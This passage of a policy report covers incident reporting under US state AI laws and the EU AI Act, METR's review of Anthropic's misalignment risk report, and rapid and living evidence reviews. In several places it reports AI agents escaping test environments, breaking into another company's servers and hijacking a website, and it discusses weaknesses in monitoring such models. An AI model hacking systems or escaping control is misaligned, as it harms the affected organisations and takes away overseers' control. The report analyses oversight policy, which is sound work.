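
The California Legislature seems to have wanted more than this. It gave as one reason for the law that incident reports would help government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But developers must file these reports only after an incident, and a dangerous capability can exist for months before one happens.

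Developers do have to report on capabilities in other ways, with slower or looser timing. In all three states, a frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" when it deploys a new or substantially changed model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report is due at or before deployment, so it can come out on the same day as the model, which is too late for a government that wants time to prepare.

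Under these laws, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, and access for evaluation does not count. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for selected companies therefore seems to have been a deployment under California's law, while giving the same model to a government tester would not be. A model used only by the company's own staff does not require a transparency report.

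For such models, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer only has to tell the state its schedule, while in New York the state's office must agree to it. These summaries are confidential, and they are the closest thing in American law to regular reporting on unreleased capabilities. If a company made its discovery the day after sending one, the next would arrive three months later. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of task that models can handle would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in that time.

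The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk as the law defines it. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would probably not have required a report under any of the three laws, though few facts about AI matter more to a government planning for the next two years.

New York could narrow this gap without a new statute. The RAISE Act authorises its new office to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could, for example, ask developers to give notice within days of a model crossing a risk threshold they have set. The laws already require developers to publish safety frameworks that define such thresholds.

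In Europe, too, developers report on capabilities mostly around product launches. Providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold, but computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Signatories of the Code also give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market.

### The dispute over Article 2(8)

It is unclear whether the EU's duty to report incidents applies to a model that is still in testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service.

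Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the think tank CEP, argues that the Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside the reporting regime. Article 2(8) exempts the activity because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, while Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. A developer in OpenAI's position therefore has no clear channel for reporting to the AI Office. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

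One of several arguments that the Act does apply concerns where the model acted. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out, and a model that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, even if nobody planned to test it there. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico similarly said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

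Another argument concerns how the developer was using the model. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any internal or external deployment. On that reading, the Act could cover a model that engineers already use for their daily work, but not one still in training, though Apollo finds the position of general-purpose models uncertain. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory text, offers some support because it exempts certain models that companies use purely internally, but not those with systemic risk.

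Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, describes a third route. The Commission could treat an escape as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

The Commission's argument is reasonable for a model that has escaped. It would be odd to require developers to report a hack by a released model but not the same hack by a more capable unreleased one. But Article 2(8) is broadly worded, and the Commission plans to judge incidents case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

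The dispute matters little for early warning about capabilities, because even the official who argued that the Act applies after an escape accepted that it does not apply during testing. If a model shows in a sealed test that it could break into a bank, but does not escape, the duty to report incidents does not apply on either reading.

### What the EU has learned so far

The Commission has received some reports anyway. In late July OpenAI and Anthropic told it privately about that summer's hacking incidents before the incidents became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI later sent it an incident report about a German website that OpenAI's agents had hijacked in the spring. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it had received the report (Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked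 German website, Commission says*).

The AI Office can also request information without waiting for developers to report it. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 29 August, about subjects such as security, outside evaluation and monitoring of released models. These requests are legally binding, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

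On 6 November, more than three months after the first disclosures, the AI Office still had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the reports the Commission received gave no overall view, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Even prompt reports do not provide an overview unless someone is responsible for combining them.

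### Private notice to governments

Companies sometimes tell governments about a discovery even when no incident has occurred. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

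Discoveries like these fit badly into the incident laws because the knowledge itself is dangerous. Private notice lets defenders start repairs before attackers know where to look, whereas a published report, however fast, would alert both at the same time.

But the warning reaches only the governments that the companies choose. Every country relies on cryptography, and officials elsewhere have little way to check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The government that receives the warning may also ask for something in return. According to the news site Digg, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more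 cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

### Risk reports that outsiders check

A developer can also publish its own risk assessment and let outsiders examine it. Anthropic did this with a report claiming that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October.

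METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

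The review appeared about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to, which is quick for a careful check and much quicker than a yearly report. But the reassurance was based on limited capability, which is what changes fastest. Three months would have mattered less if it had been based on strong safeguards. An official reading the review in October had good reason to believe that the risk had been low in July, but less reason to believe that it was still low.

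From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what they have published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The auditors will examine whether a company has met the law's transparency and safety requirements, and will assess its internal controls in detail. METR judged whether the company's conclusion about risk was correct, but these auditors will not have to, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak method.

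### Secrecy, selective disclosure and false alarms

All these arrangements leave developers much control over what others see. The state laws let them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redaction is necessary, but METR's experience suggests that it can also make a company look better than it is. In that case, the withheld examples would have made the company's monitoring look worse.

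The laws provide some protection against selective disclosure. Developers must explain the nature of each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on critical-incident risks if they warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger to the public. This may be the best protection, since an employee can report a danger before any incident occurs. The RAISE Act has no equivalent.

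Stricter rules could also make companies less willing to disclose problems. Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, fears that they will hide weaknesses if a report automatically brings punishment or a shutdown (Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). Events in Europe give this concern some support. Virkkunen has spoken of similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, yet Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that publicly disclosed incidents in July.

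Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where a manufacturer may be the only one who knows of a defect. Recall systems give companies reasons to report defects and credible penalties if they do not. The state laws partly follow this approach, because they fine a large developer for failing to report an incident and not for the incident itself. But they also fine it for breaking its own safety framework, so an honest report may expose the company to that fine. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by lowering fines for companies that report promptly.

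False alarms are harder to avoid when rules require early reports. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. The monitor would raise about 1,009 alarms, fewer than 1 per cent of them real. A law that required a report on every alarm would overwhelm a small agency. The American states avoid this by setting a very high threshold for what counts as an incident, but as a result they receive no reports of most near misses.

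A two-stage report is a better compromise. New York and Illinois at first require little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain description, and the developer may amend the report later. A company can then report on reasonable belief, before it is certain. The Commission has put more emphasis on completeness. Its spokesperson told Reuters that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. That is fair to ask of a final report, but a company trying to meet that standard in the first few days would have good reason to delay.

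## Rapid reviews and living reviews

A laboratory test or an incident report covers one model or one event. To answer a broader question, such as whether current models help novices do something dangerous, someone has to gather the relevant studies and weigh them together. Medical researchers have long done this with systematic reviews, in which they search for all relevant studies and judge them by a method they fix in advance.

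Systematic reviews take an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, according to a figure cited in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019). Much of that time can come after the evidence cut-off, the date of the review's last search. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 medical reviews from 2009 to 2011 and found a median production lag of eight months. METR's time horizon has been doubling every 4.3 months, so a report with an eight-month lag would understate it by a factor of 3.6 from the lag alone.

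Medicine has two established ways to report evidence faster. In a rapid review, reviewers openly shorten or drop some steps to meet a deadline, which mainly reduces the production lag. In a living review, they update the review whenever new evidence meets a set criterion, which mainly reduces the reporting interval.

### Where a rapid review saves time

Cochrane, an international network that produces health reviews and sets standards for them, wants rapid reviews to take no longer than six months. Its current guidance is *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024). Three of its organisers have since written a shorter tutorial, *Rapid Reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer-Streit, 2026). The right-hand column below follows these two documents.

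| Step | Full systematic review | Rapid review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can be broad | Narrow, agreed with the people who will use the answer; seven outcomes at most |
| Protocol | Public before the work starts | The same, though an internal check can replace peer review of the protocol |
| Search | Many sources, including unpublished work | At least two databases and limited searching elsewhere; a second specialist checks the search terms |
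| Screening | Two people judge every record independently | Two people judge about 20% of records, then one continues if they agree well |
| Data extraction | Two people extract the data independently | One person extracts the essentials and another checks the critical figures |
| Quality rating | Two people rate the studies | One person rates them and another verifies, at least for the main outcomes |
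| Synthesis | Statistical pooling where the studies allow it | A written summary at least; pooling if time allows |
| Peer review | Journal referees | Still expected; a one-page summary for officials can go alongside |

For screening, "agree well" means a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 or more:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of records on which the two screeners agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each keeps 10 per cent of the records, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so they have to agree on just over 96 per cent to reach 0.8.

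A review counts as rapid because it skips or shortens steps in the middle column, and its authors have to say what they cut and how that may have biased the result. A team that follows every step in ten weeks has still written a systematic review.

The guidance labels each recommendation as resting on evidence or on expert opinion, and most rest on opinion. The 20 per cent rule for screening, for example, comes from the experience of Garritty and colleagues. Better evidence supports having a second specialist check the search terms, because reviewers who skip this often miss many studies. Yet an evaluation of 128 rapid reviews found that many authors had skipped it, often for lack of time. Two studies also found that one person screening titles and abstracts misses more studies than two people do, so Cochrane advises against having one person do all the screening.

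### What the shortcuts cost in accuracy

Marshall and colleagues ran the largest test of shortened searches. They recalculated the pooled result for the main outcome of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, containing 16,088 studies, first with all the studies and then without those that a given shortcut would have missed. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with and without a treatment.

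| Shortcut | Studies kept | Result moved by less than 5% | Result moved by 20% or more | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only PubMed, a free index of medical research | 89% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| Use only the last 20 years | 77% | 71% | 10% | 11% |
| Use only the last 5 years | 25% | 19% | 19% | 49% |
| Leave out trials with under 100 people | 52% | 46% | 15% | 25% |
| Use only the largest trial | 16% | 34% | 43% | 2% |

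Searching only PubMed changed results the least, but in about one review in ten the result still moved by at least 20 per cent or disappeared. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers in which the typical respondent would accept a 10 per cent risk of a wrong answer from a rapid review. The two figures measure different things, because an odds ratio can move by 20 per cent without changing anyone's decision.

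The simulation probably overstates how well the PubMed shortcut works, because it assumes that a reviewer finds every relevant study in PubMed. In an earlier check of 120 reviews, MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, contained 92.3 per cent of the relevant articles, but the reviewers' own searches of it found only 72.6 per cent. However, the studies that the shortcuts missed were more often of poor quality, so some of the changed results may have been closer to the truth. On average, the shortcuts shifted results only slightly, if at all, in favour of or against the treatments.

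Dropping a database from the search may not save much time. Librarians in one survey needed an average of five hours to adapt a search to another database, which is very little in a process that lasts more than a year. Nobody has established whether rapid reviews are quick because of their shortcuts or because experienced, well-funded teams work on narrow questions to a strict deadline. A government that needs a review quickly may do better to pay for more reviewers than to search fewer sources.

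Shortcuts seem to change a review's overall conclusions less than its exact numbers. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* reports that 20 of 21 rapid reviews by Scotland's medicines body reached main conclusions similar to those of full reviews by its counterpart NICE. A 2018 study compared 16 pairs of rapid and full reviews on the same topics and found important differences in two. With so few pairs, the true rate of important differences could be from about 2 to 38 per cent. A reanalysis of 60 Cochrane reviews estimated that 8 to 27 per cent of conclusions were likely to change, depending on the shortcut.

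*Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* describes a harsher test, in which the search was much shorter and only one person did the screening. Three reviewers, each working alone, reached the same conclusions as the full Cochrane reviews on two cancer topics, though with less certainty on one. Two topics are too few to show how such a reduced process would work in other fields.

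### How soon a review goes out of date

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 medical reviews published between 1995 and 2005. It looked for signals that a review needed updating, such as a main result gaining or losing statistical significance, an effect changing by at least half, or new information about harm. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23 per cent of the reviews had one within two years of publication, and 7 per cent already had one at publication.

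Those reviews went out of date even though the treatments stayed the same. Shojania and colleagues counted a change of 50% as a signal, and at METR's doubling time, the time horizon grows by that much in about two and a half months. The comparison is rough because a treatment effect and a time horizon are different kinds of quantity, but it suggests that a single rapid review of AI capabilities will not stay current for long.

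### How a living review runs

Cochrane's review of e-cigarettes as an aid to quitting smoking became a living review in 2020. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce et al., 2024) describes how the team keeps it current. They run a largely automated search on the first working day of each month, and two people independently screen the results within a week. They extract data from any new study immediately, so the figures are ready if needed.

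They then publish a new version only if the evidence since the last one would change the interpretation or certainty of a finding, or would extend the review to new people, settings, products or comparisons. The first study in pregnancy was one reason to consider an update. If the evidence doesn't meet this test, they add the month's studies to a public spreadsheet and briefing documents. The team did 30 monthly searches and three full updates.

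Once a search triggers an update, the team aims to publish within three months. Butler and colleagues explain that the team delays publication to add new evidence only for certain findings, such as a new sign of serious harm from e-cigarettes or a reversal of the main result.

The authors also need a rule for ending the whole project. The e-cigarette team will consider ending monthly updates if certainty becomes high for every outcome and comparison. The BMJ, a medical journal, reassesses its living reviews after two years, according to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*. Under the reporting standard for living reviews, authors should state their plan for retiring the review or say they have none (*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*).

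Search schedules vary with the subject. The protocol for a review of Alzheimer's drugs, *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, schedules searches every six months but allows an extra update after a major regulatory approval or a pivotal trial. For AI, the release of a new frontier model could trigger an extra update.

### Update times during COVID-19

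Many living reviews were not kept up to date. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked all 25 that Cochrane had published by June 2023. Thirteen had received no updates, and only four had received more than one. The median time from search to publication was 152 days, and updated reviews typically appeared 410 days after the previous version. Six reviews had a stated schedule of updates every four to six months, and one of them kept to it.

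With a lag (*L*) of 152 days and an interval (*T*) of 410 days, the average age of the evidence is about 12 months (*L* + *T*/2). For a yearly report with a three-month lag, it is nine months. The 16 treatment and prevention reviews that De Silva and colleagues could check covered 118 relevant trials and left out another 119 that were potentially eligible.

Authors blamed lost funding, fading commitment, the work of screening (some of which software can now do) and slow editing. Of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, Cochrane published 18 within three months. It published none of the 13 later ones that quickly. Some authors thought their conclusions still held but had no easy way to tell readers so.

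Australia's living guidelines for treating COVID-19 show that much faster updating is possible. McDonald and Turner (2024), in *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*, describe how an information specialist checked journals, preprint servers and alerts every morning before the evidence team met at 9.30. The first version came out on 3 April 2020 with nine recommendations, all based on consensus. The 74th came out in May 2023 with more than 200, an average of about one version every two weeks. RECOVERY, a large British trial, posted its hydroxychloroquine results as a preprint on 15 July 2020. The next day's version of the guidelines highlighted them, before the panels had formally considered them.

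The Australians saved time mainly by narrowing their subject. They left out vaccines and testing, relied mostly on randomised trials and used other groups' living reviews for some topics. They accepted small observational studies at first, but as evidence grew they assessed only trials likely to affect an important recommendation. White, Turner and colleagues (2024) say in *Living methods for living guidelines* that outsiders pressed them to use observational evidence for some recommendations and not others. They could refuse because they had published their inclusion rules. Government funding stopped at the end of 2022, and the guidelines ended in August 2023.

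### What carries over to AI

Cochrane's rapid-review guidance covers the effects of health treatments, and its authors have not yet adapted it to other questions, such as how accurate a diagnostic test is. Some AI questions are structured like questions about treatments. For example, "Do novices do better with this model than with the internet alone?" has a group of people, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. An official who wants to know how long a task the newest model can complete should consult a tracker or a recent test instead, because that question lacks this structure.

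Even where the question fits, there may be few controlled studies. The reviews that Marshall and colleagues reanalysed pooled a median of four studies each. On a narrow AI question, a reviewer may find one or none, so missing a single study could change the answer. Marshall and colleagues note that a medical review is unlikely to mislead if it finds nothing, since it can prompt a wider search. But an official who reads that reviewers found no evidence of AI helping novices build weapons might well take it as reassurance.

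Much of the evidence on AI is also published outside journals, in preprints and company documents. The Australian team faced a similar problem, because about half the studies in the first year of its guidelines had appeared as preprints. It set conditions for using them and checked daily for retractions. It treated press releases about trials as context, because they could not directly support a recommendation without published data. The same rule would suit a developer's launch announcement, but reviewers working from public documents still could not see what the developer had left out.

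Developers may replace or withdraw a model before a study of it appears. Butler and colleagues faced a similar problem with early e-cigarette trials, which tested outdated devices. They lowered their certainty because the evidence was only indirectly relevant. The Australian team had trials showing that certain antibody drugs worked, but then new variants of the virus appeared. The team began to look at laboratory studies of whether the drugs still neutralised these variants, rather than wait for new trials. A reviewer of AI studies could likewise combine a study of people using an older model with results from a quick question-set test of its successor.

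If a 2025 model helped novices, a more capable successor probably will too, unless its developer has strengthened the safeguards. But a finding that the 2025 model did not help is weak evidence about the successor. So excluding older studies, one of the most damaging shortcuts in medicine, makes more sense in AI, but reviewers should still look at those that found an effect.

Medicine also has a common scale for certainty, called GRADE. Reviewers lower their rating for reasons such as bias in the studies, imprecise results or indirect evidence. AI research has no agreed equivalent, and precision there is a poor guide to certainty. A developer can run a test thousands of times and get a very precise score that is still weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model. Reviewers can borrow GRADE's ratings, but they need to explain how they applied them.

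### Living guidelines for generative AI

In 2023 the psychologist Claudi Bockting and four colleagues proposed in *Nature* that scientists should oversee the use of generative AI through living guidelines. The proposal came out of summits at the University of Amsterdam and concerned how researchers should use AI, not how to report on what it can do. Bockting's web page *AI & SOCIETY* still presents the article as the fundamentals of such guidelines and lists no later version.

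The European Commission has kept updating a separate set of guidelines on the same subject. In October 2024 a Commission official was planning an update for that autumn, and proposed to gather feedback, review the literature and keep "the political calendar" in mind (Arranz (2024), in *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*). The second version, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2025), is dated April 2025. The next update, on 8 May 2026, was "limited and technical", according to *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026), though it added advice on AI tools in meetings and on hidden instructions to AI systems.

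An interval of about 13 months is close to the median for Cochrane's updated COVID-19 reviews. Updating that often may be enough for advice on good conduct, because a rule that researchers should disclose their use of AI still applies when a new model is released. It would be far too slow for a guideline about capabilities.

### A 30-day review of help for novices

Suppose a health ministry asks in December 2026 whether current frontier models help people without biology training write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with using the internet alone. The ministry wants an answer in 30 days. A team experienced in systematic reviews could plan the work as follows.

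| Days | Work | Compared with a full review |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Agree the question and up to three outcomes with the ministry; publish the protocol | Kept, with fewer outcomes |
| 4–6 | Search two databases that include preprints, plus the websites of developers and testers; ask testers for unpublished results | Fewer databases, but a thorough search elsewhere |
| 7–10 | Two people screen every record | Kept |
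| 11–15 | One person extracts the data and a second checks all of it | Shortened |
| 16–19 | One person rates the studies and the certainty of the findings, and a second verifies | Shortened |
| 20–23 | Write a summary without pooling the results | Statistical pooling cut |
| 24–28 | Three outside specialists comment, and one of them looks for details that could help an attacker | Journal peer review cut |
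| 29–30 | Repeat the search, add anything new and publish | Kept, to reduce the lag |

The team keeps double screening because cutting it would save little time. If the search returns 400 records and judging each takes a minute, two people need about 13 hours in total. The 20 per cent rule would reduce that to eight. Garritty and colleagues also suggest full double screening when there are only a few hundred records.

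The team would find AISI's virus-protocol test with novices, which used models now more than a year old. If the review included only studies of current models, the team would have to exclude this test and might have no studies left. The review should include studies of older models, label their evidence as indirect, and look for question-set results that compare current models with the older ones.

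The team should also ask AISI for the raw success rates, because the published odds ratio of 4.7 doesn't show how many novices succeed. It could mean that the success rate rises from 5 per cent with only the internet to about 20 per cent with a model, or from 20 per cent to about 54 per cent.

The published review would have to admit several things:

- where the team searched, and which developers and testers did not answer its request for unpublished results
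- which current models no study had covered
- whether each study tested a model with its public safeguards switched on
- that one person extracted the data and made the first ratings, and that no journal had refereed the text
- that the team had adapted a certainty scale from medicine
- that writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out in a laboratory

If the search found nothing newer than the AISI study, an honest headline would be "Models from 2025 or earlier helped novices with this task in one study; we found no comparable test of today's models." The ministry could then pay the team to repeat the search every month and issue a clearly labelled new version when someone publishes a study of a current model. It should agree an end date and budget at the start.

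## Using AI to search, screen and draft

Much of the work in that 30-day plan is reading, sorting and copying, which language models can now do quickly. They can suggest search terms, sort abstracts by relevance, copy results from papers into a table, draft a summary, and list what changed between two versions of a report. Experts still need to choose the question and decide what the evidence shows as a whole. In 2024, four networks that produce or support reviews, including Cochrane, launched a joint AI Methods Group to advance automation, according to Jiang.

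### An automated review, step by step

Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, described a system called otto-SR that covers a review from the first search to the analysis. In a test on published Cochrane reviews, it worked roughly as follows:

1. A database search produces a list of articles.
2. A language model decides which of them meet the review's inclusion rules. According to the UBC Wiki, this is OpenAI's GPT-4.1.
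3. A second model, o3-mini, extracts the data from the included studies.
4. The system rates each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist.
5. It pools the results.
6. Two people check every discrepancy with the original review.

The revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports these results. Sensitivity is the share of relevant studies a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant studies it rejects.

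| Task | Sample | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | The same | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: accuracy | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Risk of bias: agreement with checked ratings (1 is perfect) | 345 studies from 12 reviews | 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the checklist | Not compared |

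Out of 100 relevant studies, otto-SR would miss about three, and the graduate-level researchers it was compared with would miss about 18. A veteran review team might do better than those researchers.

The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, with a total of 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After two people verified the data, results in two reviews became statistically significant and one lost its significance. Cao's first abstract reported that this took two days instead of the roughly 12 work-years it would traditionally take. That comparison overstates the time saved, because the questions and inclusion rules had already been written for the original reviews. But existing reviews do need updating, as Cochrane's out-of-date COVID-19 reviews showed.

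GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both date from early 2025. Newer models probably screen at least as well, but a team that swaps one in is no longer using the system Cao tested, so it should first run the new model on a finished review whose included studies the team already knows.

Other trials of screening had similar results. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports tests of six models on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a development set of 800 records, the best model set-up found every relevant record, while the best human result was 77.5 per cent. The researchers then validated the best combinations of model and prompt on 119,695 records. The model's perfect score needs some caution because it is the best of many attempts on the data used to choose the prompts.

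The HEDCO Institute at the University of Oregon uses AI screening in three living reviews. The software scores each new reference. Staff can accept references above 0.9 automatically, two people screen those between 0.3 and 0.9, and one person screens those below 0.3, with that decision paired with the software's. Roughly a third of references needed no human screener, a third needed one and a third needed two, which halved the manual work. This saved an estimated four weeks across the three reviews in the first update cycle.

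### Where the UN panel's 60 per cent comes from

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI assistance can cut literature-screening workloads by roughly 60 per cent in some settings. Its source is a dentistry paper by Chan and colleagues, *Assessing the article screening efficiency of artificial intelligence for Systematic Reviews* (2024). They tested ASReview, a machine-learning tool that ranks articles by likely relevance after a person gives it examples of relevant and irrelevant ones. Across six topics in periodontics, the study of gum disease, all the relevant articles appeared in the first 39.8 per cent of the ranked list on average, so the other 60.2 per cent did not need detailed screening.

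The panel was right to say "in some settings". The test covered six topics in one branch of dentistry and used a ranking tool rather than a modern chatbot. Chan and colleagues could also measure the saving only because they knew where the last relevant article was in the ranking. Someone doing a new review does not know this and will have to read further to be reasonably sure that nothing is left.

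Screening is also only one part of a review. Cutting screening time by 60 per cent would save about eight of the 13 hours set aside for it in the 30-day plan. This hardly changes the publication date for a narrow question about frontier models, where few studies exist. A report that draws on tens of thousands of papers would save far more time.

### Where expert judgement still matters

Models do less well when no checklist determines the answer. *The efficiency and accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in conducting systematic reviews* compares AI tools with a single traditional review. It reports that ranking worked well, but ChatGPT left out some data and rated the quality of studies with only low to moderate consistency. otto-SR's ratings were much better, which suggests that newer models and well-defined checklists help. AI capability research has no agreed checklist, so otto-SR's performance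 may not carry over to it.

In an assessment quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic similarly described its own model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as highly capable of supporting literature review but poorly calibrated about how new an idea was and which technical details mattered most. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none produced work that met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

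In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured judgement more directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

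The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would give a score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 tries out of 20, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance and the other models' scores were consistent with guessing.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the prompt, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

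These results are a good reason not to let a model decide which of forty findings belong in a two-page summary for ministers. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model can tell that a finished study lacks a proper control group, because *TASTE* measures agreement with a few researchers' preferences about future work. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that benchmarks rarely test whether models can judge the soundness of a method. Their own benchmark, *SoundnessBench*, tests this with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, labelled with peer reviewers' scores for soundness. That is closer to an evidence reviewer's work, though it also uses proposals rather than finished studies. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators wrote that it is unclear how far progress on one such hard-to-verify benchmark carries over to others.

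The experts were not very consistent either. They agreed with one another on 53 per cent of comparisons before discussion, about what chance would produce, and on 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68 per cent, only for judgements that they still held with strong confidence after discussion. A panel short of time could therefore ask its members how confident they are, and present their less confident judgements as open questions.

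### Four scenarios for the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has to decide how far to use these tools in reports that take several years and hundreds of authors. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the German research institute SWP, presents thought experiments about what that choice could involve in the years up to 2030. The scenarios differ in how far people trust AI and how much of the work it does. All four authors have roles in the IPCC's current round of reports, and one, Oliver Geden, is a vice-chair of a working group.

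| Scenario | Trust in AI | Automation | Main difficulty for the IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | High | High | Authors mostly verify what agents write, and chatbots blur the report's careful wording about uncertainty |
| Superior truth machine | High | Low | Outside groups use AI to produce rival "shadow" reports from the same literature |
| Anticipatory resistance | Low | Low | Authors have to work through a flood of papers largely by hand |
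| Public backlash | Low | High | Any use of AI damages the report's credibility |

Buck and colleagues argue that the IPCC both summarises research and gives governments an agreed account of climate science, which they rarely reopen in later negotiations. AI could improve the summary but weaken governments' agreement on it. Member governments would also have to approve any comprehensive AI policy by consensus, which could take a long time.

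They expect the IPCC to adopt a policy between banning AI and requiring it, with common rules for authors. In one survey they cite, non-native English speakers needed 91 per cent more time to read papers and 51 per cent more to write them, so a ban on AI translation would disadvantage those authors most.

The IPCC could also release curated statements and confidence terms for training AI models, license tools based on its reports, or make an agreement with a large AI company. It could also set criteria for comparing AI-assisted assessments with traditional ones. This last option seems the most useful for faster reporting, because a panel could test it on one chapter before changing its whole process.

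Whether to offer an official chatbot is a harder choice. Officials will put the report into other companies' chatbots if there isn't one, as some users already do. But two officials who ask an official chatbot the same question may get slightly different answers. Buck and colleagues treat this variation as a basic feature of current models, but they also describe a chatbot that only reproduces the report's paragraphs word for word. That would work as a better search box and avoid most of the problem.

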